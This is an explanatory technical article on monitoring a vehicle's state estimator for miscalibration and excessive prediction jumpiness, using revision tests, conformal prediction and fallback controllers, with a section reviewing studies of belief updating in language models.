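Engineers may want to judge a single series, such as the estimator's changing probability that the junction will be clear at T. Movement is never negative, so its average limits how often it can be large. For a probability that starts at 50%, expected movement is at most 0.25, so the chance of a movement of 5 or more is at most 0.25/5 = 5%.

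This cut-off is very cautious. Augenblick and Rabin reduce it to 2.69 by also bounding the variance of the movement, and to about 2.07 with a longer proof. Their numerical search suggests that the true value is close to 1.31. Suppose a probability rises from 50% to 80% and then swings between 80% and 20%. Each swing from one to the other adds 0.36 to the movement, so the series passes the original cut-off and the three lower ones after 14, 8, 6 and 4 swings, respectively.

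For large swings, it is more efficient to count *crossings*, the times a series passes from a low level a to a high level b or back again. Suppose the probability is now 20%. Its expected later value is also 20%, so the chance that it ever reaches 80% is at most 0.2/0.8 = 1/4. The same argument applied to the opposite event gives at most 1/4 for the way back. In general, as Denain and Steinhardt report,

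Pr(at least n crossings) ≤ [the larger of a/b and (1 − b)/(1 − a)]ⁿ.

Three crossings between 20% and 80% therefore have a probability of at most 1.6%, and ten have a probability of less than one in a million. For swings between 40% and 60%, eight crossings are enough to reject the series at the 5% level. The movement would reach even its lowest cut-off only after more than 30 such swings. The engineers must choose the two levels before they see the data. The natural choice is the pair of probabilities at which A's planner changes its decision.

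A single series can't be tested in a comparable way for too little movement. Augenblick and Rabin give the example of a politician who will win an election unless he makes a gaffe first. Suppose 100 days are left and he has a 50% chance of getting through them without one. A correct forecaster raises his probability of winning slightly after each day without a gaffe. If no gaffe comes, which happens half the time, the probability climbs to 100% with a total movement of about 0.003, although the expected movement was 0.25. A smooth rise to certainty therefore isn't evidence of a fault.

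With many series, engineers can average movement minus uncertainty reduction over all the steps and test whether the average differs from zero. Augenblick and Rabin also report the ratio of average movement to average uncertainty reduction, which should be 1. A ratio of 1.2 means 20% too much movement. The usual normal approximation fails when the movements are tiny, as in the politician's case, so they suggest using it only when the movements add up to at least 3. In their simulations of a forecaster who gave each piece of evidence 20% too much weight, the test detected the fault in 62% of samples that each contained 100 series, while a test for correlation between successive revisions detected it in 14%. Neither test was much use with only ten series.

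### Point predictions have no scale

If an estimator reports only a best guess of B's position, with no variance, we cannot tell from the guesses alone whether they fluctuate too much. Augenblick and Rabin prove that for any series of such guesses, there is some situation in which a correct forecaster would produce it with probability arbitrarily close to 1.

A small example shows how. The prediction is 50 metres now, and one second later it will be 55 metres with probability 0.99 or −445 metres with probability 0.01. The average is

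0.99 × 55 + 0.01 × (−445) = 50,

so the martingale property holds, yet the prediction moves up by 5 metres almost every time. The next step can have the same structure in the opposite direction, and so on, which produces a prediction that bounces back and forth for as long as we like without breaking any rule.

Before the first step, the variance of the next prediction alone is about 2,475 square metres, so a correct estimator would have to report a standard deviation of at least about 50 metres. Rare, enormous moves therefore can't explain the fluctuations of an estimator that reports 4 metres. Predicted probabilities can be tested without a separately reported variance, because the variance of a yes-or-no event follows from its probability.

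Meteorologists call large changes between successive forecasts of the same day *jumpiness*. A series of single predicted temperatures can't show whether the forecasts are too jumpy, because it gives no variance. An ensemble forecast, which runs the weather model many times from slightly different starting conditions, provides one. If the variance for Saturday's temperature falls from 9 to 4 square degrees between Wednesday's forecast and Thursday's, the squared revision should average 5 square degrees. A change of 4 degrees would then be unusual but believable, since changes at least that large have about a 7% chance if the errors are Gaussian.

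### The revision test for B's position

For a state with a claimed variance Pₜ, the identity becomes

E[(μₜ₊₁ − μₜ)² | Iₜ] = Pₜ − E[Pₜ₊₁ | Iₜ].

The expected squared revision equals the expected fall in claimed variance. The next measurement will remove part of the present uncertainty, and that part appears as a revision. If the state has several components, the same equation holds with covariance matrices.

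In the junction example, A reports variances of 16, 9, 4 and 1 square metres as T approaches. The squared revisions should therefore average 7, 5 and 3 square metres, or 15 in total. The actual revisions were +5, −5 and +3 metres.

| Revision | Expected square | Actual square | Actual divided by expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 4 s to 3 s before T | 7 m² | 25 m² | 3.57 |
| From 3 s to 2 s before T | 5 m² | 25 m² | 5.00 |
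| From 2 s to 1 s before T | 3 m² | 9 m² | 3.00 |
| Total | 15 m² | 59 m² | 11.57 |

If the predictions are Gaussian and correct, the last column's total has a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, which exceeds 11.34 only 1% of the time. A can add these terms, unlike those for the four prediction errors, because the revisions are uncorrelated. The revisions are already suspicious, although the errors in this encounter looked harmless. Without the Gaussian assumption, the evidence is much weaker, because we then know only that a total of 59 or more has a probability of at most 15/59, or about 25%.

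Over many encounters, the engineers can compare the average total movement with the 18 square metres that A's specification allows, which is 1.2 times the fall in claimed variance. For a correct Gaussian estimator, the ratio of movement to that fall has a standard error of about 0.1 after 74 encounters, so the engineers need roughly a hundred encounters to tell a ratio of 1.0 from one of 1.2.

For a Kalman filter that tracks a single quantity, this test gives the same result as the innovation test. The filter described earlier moved its estimate from 30 to 31 metres while its variance fell from 4 to 3. The squared revision divided by the fall in variance is 1²/1 = 1, which equals the normalised innovation squared for that step. The revision test is more useful than the innovation test when engineers can't see the innovations, as with a neural network that turns camera images directly into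 predicted paths, or when later software changes a filter's output before the planner receives it.

### What the ratio reveals about the claimed variances

The next table shows how the ratio of movement to the fall in claimed variance behaves for six estimators. The first five make the same predictions and differ only in their claimed variances. The sixth adds a small random error to each prediction. All errors are Gaussian with mean zero.

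| Estimator | Claimed variances (m²) | Fall | Average movement | Ratio | Outcomes within two claimed standard deviations, 1 s before T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct claims | 16, 9, 4, 1 | 15 | 15 | 1.0 | 95% |
| Half the true variances | 8, 4.5, 2, 0.5 | 7.5 | 15 | 2.0 | 84% |
| Double the true variances | 32, 18, 8, 2 | 30 | 15 | 0.5 | 99.5% |
| 5 added to each | 21, 14, 9, 6 | 15 | 15 | 1.0 | over 99.9% |
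| 0.9 subtracted from each | 15.1, 8.1, 3.1, 0.1 | 15 | 15 | 1.0 | 47% |
| Declared jitter | 18.5, 11.5, 6.5, 3.5 | 15 | 30 | 2.0 | 95% |

If an estimator scales all its variances by the same factor, the ratio can be used to detect this before any outcome is known. But the ratio depends only on differences between claimed variances, so adding a constant to all of them, or subtracting one, leaves it at 1.0. Only a test against outcomes or measurements can detect such a shift. Adding 5 only makes the predictions less sharp, but subtracting 0.9 is dangerous because, one second before T, the estimator claims a standard deviation of 0.32 metres when the true one is 1 metre, and more than half of the outcomes fall outside its region.

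An estimator can also pass this test without using all the available information. Augenblick and Rabin point out that someone who never sees a particular signal still satisfies the identity, as long as they update correctly on everything else. If A's estimator used only the radar and not the camera, its predictions would be worse, but its ratio could still be 1.0.

### Calibrated predictions that jump

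The last row of the table shows why calibration isn't enough. In that row, the estimator adds an independent random error with a mean of zero and a variance of 2.5 square metres to each prediction. This *jitter* might come from a predictor that averages a few randomly drawn future paths. The estimator includes the jitter in its claimed variances, which rise to 18.5, 11.5, 6.5 and 3.5.

At every horizon, the errors are exactly as large as claimed. The PIT histograms are flat, and a coverage monitor would run for years without evidence of a fault. But each revision now contains two jitter errors, one that disappears with the old prediction and one that arrives with the new one. The expected squared revisions are therefore

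7 + 5 = 12, 5 + 5 = 10 and 3 + 5 = 8,

which add up to 30. The claimed variance still falls by only 15, because the 2.5 is in both the first and the last claim.

These predictions aren't a martingale. If the jitter pushes one prediction too high, the next tends to come back down, and the first two revisions have a correlation of −0.23. The estimator could use its previous prediction to improve the current one but doesn't, and the revision test detects this. The sharpness clause in A's specification would also reject the jitter, since the last two claimed standard deviations are above their limits. But it would reject an honest estimator in fog too, because it can't distinguish uncertainty that the estimator could remove from uncertainty that it couldn't.

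Augenblick and Rabin describe an extreme case of calibrated forecasts that fail the test. A forecaster receives a stream of signals about a yes-or-no question, each right 75% of the time, and reports a probability based only on the latest signal. The reports, either 75% or 25%, are perfectly calibrated. But two successive signals disagree 37.5% of the time, so after 20 signals the average movement is about 1.8, while the uncertainty hasn't fallen.

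A can monitor this clause continuously with a bet of the kind described in the previous section. If S is the sum of squared revisions in an encounter, the monitor multiplies its wealth by

0.7 + 0.3 × S/18.

When the estimator meets the clause, the factor averages at most 1, so an alarm level of 100 again limits the chance of a false alarm over the monitor's lifetime to 1%. This bound doesn't depend on the shape of the error distribution, and the test doesn't require data on where B went. With the jittery estimator, the wealth reaches 100 after roughly 40 encounters.

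### Why smoothing doesn't repair the fault

A common way to smooth jumpy predictions is to report the average of the new prediction and the last reported one. For the jittery predictions, this reduces the average movement from 30 to about 7.7 and the ratio from 2.0 to 0.5, which satisfies A's one-sided fluctuation clause.

However, the smoothed predictions respond slowly. If B brakes hard and the best prediction of its position drops by 20 metres, the smoothed prediction has dropped by 10 metres after the first update, 15 after the second and 17.5 after the third. During those seconds A uses a stale prediction, and the direction of the next revision is predictable because the prediction is still catching up. Smoothing averages out some of the jitter, lowering the error variance one second before T from 3.5 to 3.0. But at two and three seconds before T, smoothing raises the error variance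 slightly above the value the estimator reports.

Smoothing does more damage when the original predictions were good. Applied to the correct estimator in the table, it reduces the average movement from 15 to 4.6 but more than doubles the error variance one second before T, from 1 to about 2.2. If the software keeps reporting the old variances, the estimator becomes overconfident, and only about 83% of outcomes fall within two claimed standard deviations. It is better to remove the jitter at its source, or to combine successive predictions with weights that depend on how much new information each contains, as a Kalman filter does.

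Too little movement therefore deserves attention too, since it means that the estimator's claimed uncertainty shrinks faster than its predictions respond to evidence. The most extreme case is the earlier estimator that predicts 50 metres all four times. Its claimed variance falls from 16 to 1, although its observations never change the prediction. But the harmless estimator that doubles all its variances also has a low ratio, 0.5. A specification can add a lower limit, such as 0.8, as long as engineers treat a breach as a reason to check coverage and not as proof of danger.

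### Forecasters, a baseball algorithm and betting markets

Augenblick and Rabin applied their test to three sets of real forecasts.

| Forecasts | Number of events | Number of probabilities | Ratio of movement to uncertainty reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers on world politics, 2011–2014 | 291 | 593,218 | 1.20 |
| The FanGraphs algorithm on baseball games, 2006–2010 | 11,753 | 926,083 | 0.93 |
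| Prices on the Betfair betting market for sports | 286,257 | 7,422,530 | 1.05 |

The 3,408 volunteers' forecasts moved 20% more than they should have, a ratio of 1.20. Errors in recording the probabilities could produce the same pattern, because random noise always adds movement. But the noise would need a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points for probabilities near 50%, which seems too large for slips and rounding. The tendency also persisted within individuals. Among those who made more forecasts than average, excess movement in the first half of a year correlated at 0.71 with excess movement in the second half.

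The FanGraphs algorithm estimates a team's chance of winning from how earlier games in similar situations ended. Its estimates moved about 7% too little. One possible reason is that baseball changed. If teams that led 3–1 in the ninth inning used to win 90% of the time and now always win, the algorithm's estimate stays at 90% until the game ends, then jumps to 100%. That jump is small compared with the uncertainty it removes. An algorithm like this can be calibrated on the data it was built from and still fail the test, because it uses only the current situation and not how the game reached it.

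On the betting market, many of the excess changes came from very small trades. Without those trades the ratio was 1.01, close to the ideal of 1, but Augenblick and Rabin note that this average combines too much movement early in games with too little near the end.

In an experiment reported in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021), people judged how likely one of two possibilities was after seeing a signal of known accuracy. They overreacted when the signal was right less than about 64% of the time and underreacted when it was more reliable. Sports betting and options on the S&P 500 share index showed the same pattern. Months before the options expired, when a day's news is weak evidence about the final price, the probabilities implied by option prices moved too much. In the last two weeks they moved by the right amount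 or too little. Market prices are an imperfect record of beliefs because they also reflect how much risk traders will accept, but the experiment doesn't have that problem.

A's engineers should therefore compare movement with the fall in variance at each step as well as in total. Suppose the squared revisions averaged 10.5, 3 and 1.5 square metres instead of 7, 5 and 3. The total would still be 15, even though the estimator overreacts to early, weak evidence and underreacts to the good evidence it gets when B is close.

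### Language models

Researchers have recently run similar tests on language models, which often revise a stated view as they reason. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, asked whether the starting view predicts the direction of the change. They fit the regression

Δb = β₁ × b + β₀ + error,

where b is the confidence in a claim before a reasoning step, on a scale from 0 to 1, and Δb is the change that follows. The slope β₁ is the *Martingale Score*. It should be zero. If it is positive, high confidence tends to rise further and low confidence to fall further, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment. In terms of movement, an entrenched forecaster becomes certain with too little movement. A score of 0.10 means that a view held with 90% confidence can be expected to gain 4 percentage points more per step than a view held with 50%.

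He et al. tested six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4. Newer models have since replaced all six. The questions came from forecasting sites, a discussion forum where people invite others to change their minds, and reviews of papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. The models either reasoned step by step or debated a copy of themselves, and some runs added an instruction to think critically or to stick to their first view. With step-by-step reasoning, 51 of the 54 combinations of model, question source and instruction had a positive score. The average score was 0.037 for forecasting, 0.086 for paper reviews and 0.103 for the discussion forum. When the models debated forecasting questions, no score differed significantly from zero.

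On the forecasting questions, scores further from zero were associated with worse Brier scores. There was no such association for the paper reviews, where the answer treated as correct was the conference's decision, which is partly a matter of chance.

He and colleagues had a second language model, GPT-4o, judge how confident each reasoning step sounded rather than asking the models for probabilities, so the confidence figures need careful interpretation. GPT-4o's judgements had correlations of 0.72 to 0.88 with those of two people and three other models. Despite this good agreement, a judge that systematically rates longer arguments as more confident could produce a positive score by itself, and other judges might share that bias. The study also covers reasoning without new external evidence, whereas A receives a new measurement before every revision.

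Random errors by the judge cause a different problem. If the judge reads a confidence too high by chance, the next reading will probably be lower, so the change looks as if it depends on the starting value. Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, calculated the effect for a perfectly rational forecaster. With reading errors of variance σ², the slope tends towards

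−σ² / (variance of the true beliefs + σ²),

and each step appears to have 2σ² of extra movement. For example, if true beliefs have a standard deviation of 0.3 and readings have random errors of 0.1, the slope is −0.10. This is as large as the scores that He and colleagues report, but in the opposite direction. Random errors therefore can't explain the entrenchment that He and colleagues found, and have probably made it look smaller than it was.

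Akke and colleagues correct the slope by using the previous reading in place of the current one, because the previous reading's error is unrelated to the next change. They correct movement by estimating the noise from how much successive changes tend to cancel out, then subtracting it. They tried both corrections on a simulated rational forecaster with noisy readings. The uncorrected slope was −0.035, and the corrected slope was 0.002, which is indistinguishable from zero.

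They then tested five newer models, among them GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on choosing which chemical or biological experiments to run next, with the results shown after each batch. Even with the corrections, all five overreacted to new data on every dataset for which Akke and colleagues could measure beliefs. The first results changed the models' beliefs about three times as much as later ones did. Models that only reasoned grew more attached to their first view, while models that received a few noisy results gave those results too much weight. This difference between the tasks may explain why the findings seem to contradict the entrenchment result. Akke and colleagues also inferred beliefs from the experiments the models chose, and these agreed well with the beliefs the judge had read in the reasoning.

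Engineers shouldn't apply the movement correction to A's estimator, because the correction is meant for errors in reading a belief, not errors in the prediction that the system acts on. In the jitter example, successive revisions cancel out in the pattern that the correction is designed to detect, so it would subtract 5 square metres per step and reduce the movement from 30 to 15. The fault would no longer show up in the test, but the planner would still receive jumpy predictions.

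Multiple-choice questions need no judge, because the model's output gives an exact probability for each answer. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, answer the same question repeatedly with its earlier answers in its context. Those answers came from the model's own probabilities, so they contained no new information about the question, and the average probabilities should have stayed constant. But they drifted for about the first five answers and then settled. Most of the drift disappeared when the prompt already contained five answers that the model had given independently. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a steady average is necessary for a martingale but doesn't prove one, since upward and downward drifts can cancel out.

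For forecasts with known outcomes, the identity links movement to accuracy. A calibrated forecaster's expected Brier score equals its expected uncertainty, so its average movement should equal the fall in its average Brier score. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) recorded the probabilities that language-model agents gave while researching forecasting questions. On 229 questions, one agent's average Brier score fell from 0.200 to 0.160 between its first and last recorded forecasts. If both sets of forecasts were calibrated, the squared revisions should have added up to an average of about 0.04 per question, the equivalent of one change of 20 percentage points. A much larger sum would mean that the agent kept changing its forecast without learning enough to justify it.

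Another check, which can be run before outcomes are known, looks for contradictions between forecasts on related questions. *The best forecasters agree with themselves*, by the forecasting company FutureSearch, gives the example of an agent that forecasts an 8% chance of Russia invading any European country other than Ukraine and a 7% chance of it invading Austria. These forecasts don't break the laws of probability, but they imply that an invasion would almost certainly be of Austria. FutureSearch had a language model repair such contradictions in the forecasts of nine agents. The agents whose forecasts needed the smallest changes were generally the most accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.85. That figure is the company's own and is based on only nine agents. The check also doesn't test how a forecast on one question changes over time.

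## Finding the cause of an alarm and responding to it

When a monitor raises an alarm, vehicle A has to respond within seconds, while its engineers may need weeks to repair the fault. A can first respond to many faults in the same way, by slowing down and waiting, but the repair depends on the cause. The calibration and fluctuation checks together narrow down the cause, because faults that look alike in one check often differ in the other.

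### Reading the two checks together

In the table, calibration has failed if the errors are larger than claimed. Fluctuation is the ratio of movement to the fall in claimed variance, and it should be about 1.

| Calibration | Fluctuation | Likely cause | What to examine first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | High | Overconfident covariance, a sensor noisier than assumed, or a biased motion model | The average revision, then each sensor's innovations |
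| Failed | Normal | A constant bias, or an error shared by all the predictions that the variances leave out | The average error, and a second sensor |
| Failed | Low | Ignored evidence: heavy smoothing, a gate that rejects good readings, or a frozen sensor | The age of the readings and the number rejected |
| Passed | High | Jitter that the claimed variances include | Random sampling inside the predictor |
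| Passed | Normal | No fault that these checks can detect | Sharpness |
| Passed | Low | Claimed variances that are too large | Sharpness |

A constant bias moves every prediction of B's position by the same distance, so it cancels out when A subtracts one prediction from the next, but a bias in the motion model usually changes as T approaches. Suppose the model assumes that B will keep its speed, but drivers near this junction slow down by 1 metre per second every second. The predictions made four, three, two and one seconds before T are then 8, 4.5, 2 and 0.5 metres too far along the road. Successive predictions move back by 3.5, 2.5 and 1.5 metres on average, and the squares of these revisions add 20.75 square metres to the expected movement of 15, which raises the ratio to 2.4. Variances that are too small could produce the same ratio, but then the revisions would go in both directions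 equally often. Engineers should look at the average revision before they change any noise figures.

Two faults can also cancel out. In the earlier example, smoothing reduced a correct estimator's movement from 15 to 4.6 square metres. If the smoothed estimator also claimed only a third of the original variances, the variances it claimed would fall by 5 square metres, and the ratio would be 0.9, which looks normal.

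Lanegger, Oleynikova and colleagues (2026) tested how well jumpiness alone reveals a failing estimator in *When Your State Estimator Has Lost The Plot*. Their flying robot ran three estimators, which combined an inertial sensor with a camera, a lidar or a radar. They mostly labelled an estimator faulty when its velocity disagreed with the other two, and measured jumpiness as the amount of rapid variation in each velocity estimate. With thresholds tuned on the same recordings, this measure detected 60% of the faulty periods for the camera estimator, 58% for the lidar and 51% for the radar. Between 61% and 84% of the alarms were correct. Slow drift and complete sensor dropouts were hard to detect, as the "low" rows of the table suggest. High jumpiness is therefore useful evidence of a fault, but a normal level is only weak evidence that the estimator is healthy.

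### Separating bias from a wrong variance

Bias and overconfidence both make errors large compared with the claimed variance, but they need different fixes. *Credible Uncertainty Quantification under Noise and System Model Mismatch* (Yan, Hsu and Sun, 2025) gives a procedure for telling them apart.

The procedure starts with a sign-flip test for bias. It divides each error by its claimed standard deviation, or does the matrix equivalent if the state has several components. Without bias, the rescaled errors s should be symmetric around zero, so reversing some of their signs at random should make no difference. The test statistic is the average over all pairs of

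|sᵢ + sⱼ| − |sᵢ − sⱼ|.

For each pair of errors, the software subtracts the size of their difference from the size of their sum, then averages the results. Errors of 3 and 2 give 5 − 1 = 4, while errors of 3 and −2 give 1 − 5 = −4, so the average is large when most errors have the same sign. The software then flips the signs of the errors at random at least 1,000 times and recalculates the average each time. If fewer than 5% of the new averages are at least as large as the original, it reports a bias.

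Next comes the *noncredibility index*, or NCI. For each case, the software calculates the normalised estimation error squared (NEES) twice, once with the claimed covariance and once with the actual mean squared error matrix. The index is

NCI = average of 10 × log₁₀(NEES as claimed / NEES with the actual matrix).

An estimator that reports half the true variance scores +3, and one that reports double scores −3. If the first test found no bias, a score above 0.5 means the estimator is overconfident, a score below −0.5 means it is too cautious, and anything between is acceptable. The acceptable range allows the reported variance to be off by about 12%.

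If the first test found a bias, the software subtracts the average error from the estimates and recalculates the NCI. A score below −0.5 then means the estimates were both biased and too cautious, and a score near zero means they were only biased. A score above 0.5 is ambiguous because some bias may remain.

Two scoring rules then help to resolve the ambiguity. The negative log-likelihood penalises overconfidence more heavily than caution. The energy score does the opposite. It is the average distance from the predicted positions to the outcome, minus half the average distance between two predicted positions. The software halves and doubles the claimed covariance and records how both scores change. If all four changes make the scores worse, the covariance was about right and the verdict is bias alone. Otherwise it computes, for each score,

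(2 × |change from halving| − |change from doubling|) / |change from doubling|.

If this is larger for the log-likelihood than for the energy score, the verdict is bias with overconfidence. If not, it is bias alone.

Yan and colleagues simulated six conditions, with 50 trials of each and 100 errors per trial. The accuracy ranged from 80% to 100%.

| True condition | Correct verdicts out of 50 | Most common mistake |
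|---|---|---|
| No fault | 47 | 3 called biased |
| Overconfident | 42 | 6 called free of faults |
| Too cautious | 45 | 4 called biased as well |
| Biased | 40 | 10 called too cautious as well |
| Biased and overconfident | 41 | 9 called only biased |
| Biased and too cautious | 50 | none |

For a safety engineer, the worst mistakes are the 15 trials in which the procedure missed overconfidence. Nine of these are in the fifth row, and the probes partly explain them. For Gaussian errors, doubling the claimed variance improves the scores only if the claim is below about 70% of the true variance, so the probes miss milder overconfidence. The comparison with simpler methods is less convincing because Yan and colleagues report that a test based on the NEES alone identified none of the purely overconfident cases, although a standard NEES test should detect most of them from 100 errors.

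They also used real data from a radio tag that measured its distance to eight fixed anchors. In all six periods when the tag was still, the estimates were biased and the claimed uncertainty was too large. The procedure found both faults in five periods and only the bias in the other. This result is good but narrow, because the estimates were not overconfident in any of the periods.

The procedure needs the true errors, so A can't run it while approaching the junction. Engineers can run it on logged encounters, once they know where B went, or on drives with a more accurate reference system.

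### How past errors set the width of a region

Until the engineers have repaired the estimator, A can use its record of past errors to decide how wide the prediction regions should be. *Conformal prediction* does this without assuming that the errors are Gaussian. Suppose A has recorded nine errors for predictions two seconds ahead, one from each of nine encounters. In order of size, they are

0.4, 0.9, 1.1, 1.6, 2.0, 2.3, 3.1, 4.2 and 6.5 metres.

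Lindemann, Qin and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification*, give the rule for a miss rate of at most α. With k past errors, take the one with rank

p = (k + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

For 80% coverage, the rule uses the eighth smallest past error (10 × 0.8 = 8), so the region extends 4.2 metres on either side of the next prediction. The next error is equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 10 among the ten errors, so it has an 80% chance of being among the eight smallest. For 90% coverage, the region extends 6.5 metres on either side. For 95%, the rule requires a tenth past error, but there are only nine, so the region has to cover the whole road. A needs at least 19 past errors for a useful 95% region.

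The rule also works when each error is divided by the estimator's claimed standard deviation. The region then widens as that standard deviation grows, and the selected value is the number of standard deviations that A should allow.

The argument about ranks requires the errors to be *exchangeable*, meaning that every order is equally likely. Nine errors from clear days and a tenth from fog aren't exchangeable, because the tenth is more likely to be the largest. Successive errors in one encounter aren't exchangeable either, because each tends to be close to the one before.

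Even with exchangeable errors, the guarantee is an average over situations, so the region can miss too often in rain. It is also an average over possible records of past errors, so with only nine errors, A's actual coverage varies around 80% with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points.

Feldman, Harp and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing*, applied the rule to a warning system for test pilots. They simulated aircraft with uncertain characteristics until 50 runs had exceeded a limit on sideways acceleration, and set the alarm threshold from the readings 0.25 seconds before each failure. The rule then caps the fraction of unsafe flights that get no warning in time. With 50 unsafe runs, the lowest cap it can guarantee is 1 in 51, or about 2%. They built ten monitors and tested them on 500 simulated flights, and the average miss rate stayed below the chosen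 cap. The guarantee carries over to a real flight only if the simulator's aircraft resemble the real one, and a quarter of a second is barely enough time for a person to react.

### Adjusting the width as outcomes arrive

*Adaptive conformal inference*, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced in 2021, drops the requirement of exchangeability. It selects the rank with a working miss rate αₜ, which it adjusts after every outcome:

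αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − eₜ).

Here α is the target miss rate, γ is a step size, and eₜ is 1 for a miss and 0 for a hit. With a target of 5% and a step size of 0.005, a miss lowers αₜ by 0.00475, which widens the next region, and a hit raises it by 0.00025. If αₜ falls to zero or below, the region covers everything.

The proof of long-run coverage is short. Adding up all the updates gives

(average miss rate) − α = (α₁ − αₜ₊₁) / (γt).

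The working rate can't go far below 0, because below 0 the region covers everything and the next outcome must be a hit. It can't go far above 1 either, because there the region is empty. The right-hand side therefore shrinks towards zero as t grows, whatever the data.

But the guarantee tightens slowly. With the figures above, the gap between coverage and the target after t predictions is at most about 191/t. At ten predictions per second, A would have to drive for 32 minutes before the guarantee came within one percentage point of the target. *SPLICE* (2026), a method for filling in missing values in time series, has a similar bound. Over 2,184 hourly steps, it guarantees coverage only to within 4.6 percentage points of the target, although the measured coverage was much closer.

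The long-run average is also a poor guide to the first seconds of a new danger. Suppose A's stored errors come from all kinds of weather. On a clear road its predictions are better, so hits accumulate and αₜ climbs to 0.30. If fog then set in and the regions kept missing even as they widened, αₜ would reach zero only after 64 misses in a row, which takes 6.4 seconds at ten predictions per second. When A predicts four seconds ahead, it also has to wait four seconds to detect the first miss. If A updates αₜ only once per encounter, αₜ needs 64 encounters to reach zero.

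Researchers have proposed partial remedies. *When World Models Lie* (2026) keeps the region at its maximum width at the start, when data are scarce. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) handles late outcomes by running a separate sequence of updates for each phase of the delay, much like the interleaved bets described earlier. Long-run coverage still holds, but each sequence takes longer to reach that coverage because it receives only some of the outcomes.

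The standard rule also reacts to a near miss and a collision in the same way. *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments* (Wu, Ong and colleagues, 2026) enlarges the correction in proportion to the harm. The paper tests this on several simulated systems, including a car that has to climb a hill. With a target of 10%, the car broke its limits in 1.53% of steps, compared with 5.98% under the standard rule. But under the standard rule with a target of 1%, the car broke them in 0.89% of steps and had a slightly better task score. Much of the gain on this benchmark may therefore come from greater caution overall, which engineers can also get by choosing a stricter target.

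### Widening or refitting

*Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (Lin, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) compares widening the region with both widening it and refitting the predictor, in simulations of a small car in a hallway and a race car on a track with other vehicles. The monitor predicts the car's path five steps ahead and calculates how much the car's distance from the nearest obstacle will exceed the required minimum. It raises an alarm if this margin is smaller than the adaptive allowance for error. The first figure in each cell is the share of violations that the monitor predicted, and the second is the share of its alarms that were correct.

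| Conditions not seen in training | Predictions alone | With adaptive regions | With adaptive regions and refitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small car, five lidar beams missing | 48%, 100% | 56%, 92% | 94%, 76% |
| Small car, noisy lidar | 79%, 97% | 96%, 61% | 98%, 79% |
| Race car, up to five other vehicles instead of one | 82%, 71% | 97%, 54% | 98%, 59% |

With noisy lidar or heavier traffic, widening was enough to predict nearly all violations, but it caused many false alarms, and refitting removed some of them. With missing beams, widening helped little, but refitting nearly doubled the share of violations predicted and lengthened the average warning time from about 3 steps to 4.75.

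These conditions were favourable because the monitor knew the exact positions of the car and the obstacles. Refitting also needs recorded runs from the new conditions and many training passes over them, 80 for the race car and 2,000 to 4,000 for the small car, so a car can't refit its predictor in the time it takes to reach a junction. Lin and colleagues found that a refitted predictor could get worse in familiar conditions, so they kept the old predictors and selected among them during operation.

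Widening the regions is quick and doesn't require knowing the cause, but it is a poor remedy for bias. If A's predictions are always about 5 metres too far along the road, with a standard deviation of 1 metre, a symmetric region needs to extend 6.6 metres each way to cover 95% of outcomes. After the engineers remove the bias, 2 metres each way is enough. Wider regions can also cause unnecessary emergency stops. In *Predictive Zonotope Reduction*, Krsmanović, Kohn and colleagues try to reduce these stops by keeping a monitor's set of possible states as tight as they safely can.

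### Switching to a fallback

If A can't trust its predictions even after widening them, it needs a way to act without them. A *fallback controller* is a simpler controller with a limited, well-tested task, such as stopping before the junction. It can respond to undiagnosed faults, as long as it doesn't use the faulty estimator.

The timing of the alarm matters most. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026) distinguishes safe states from recoverable ones, from which the fallback can still keep the system safe. Suppose A is travelling at 10 metres per second and B's lane begins 4 metres before the middle of the junction. Two seconds before T, A is 16 metres from B's lane. With a delay of half a second and braking at 5 metres per second squared, it needs 5 + 10 = 15 metres to stop. One second before T, it has 6 metres left. A is still safe because it has not reached B's lane, but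 its state is no longer recoverable because the fallback cannot stop it in time. An alarm about the last of the four predictions therefore comes too late for this fallback to use.

*Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring* (2026) reports a similar limit for a walking robot. Its monitor switches to a balancing controller if the robot seems unable to recover or if the monitor's uncertainty is too high. Under the hardest pushes, the monitor predicted a fall with high confidence an average of 0.58 seconds before the robot's torso hit the ground, which might be enough time to soften the fall.

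*RESCUE* (2026), a study of monitors for robots, evaluates each monitor together with its response, because an alarm helps only if an effective action is still available and the expected benefit outweighs the harm from false alarms. Detection alone can achieve very little. In *Kalman-Inspired Runtime Stability and Recovery in Hybrid Reasoning Systems* (2026), a monitor detected instability in 79% of episodes, but the system recovered in only 3% of the detected cases. When the experimenters removed the system's ability to fall back on other tools for gathering evidence, it never recovered. Lanegger and colleagues suggest comparable responses for robots: resetting the estimator, switching to another one or turning off a faulty sensor.

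If an alarm arrives in time and the planned action is dangerous, it is reasonable for A to use the fallback. Otherwise, A can drive with wider regions where that is still safe, and leave refitting to the engineers. Stopping also has risks, such as a collision from behind, so a weak alarm may justify only slowing down.

### What automatic widening hides

Adaptive conformal inference reaches its target long-run coverage with any estimator, however bad, so the coverage of the corrected regions is no evidence that the estimator works. Suppose the true standard deviation of the errors slowly grows from 1 to 5 metres while the estimator keeps reporting 1 metre. The corrected regions grow from about 2 to 10 metres on either side and their coverage stays near 95%, while the coverage of the raw regions falls to 31%. A monitor that receives only the corrected regions would raise no alarm, and the problem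 might first be noticed when the regions have become so wide that a car hardly ever crosses a junction.

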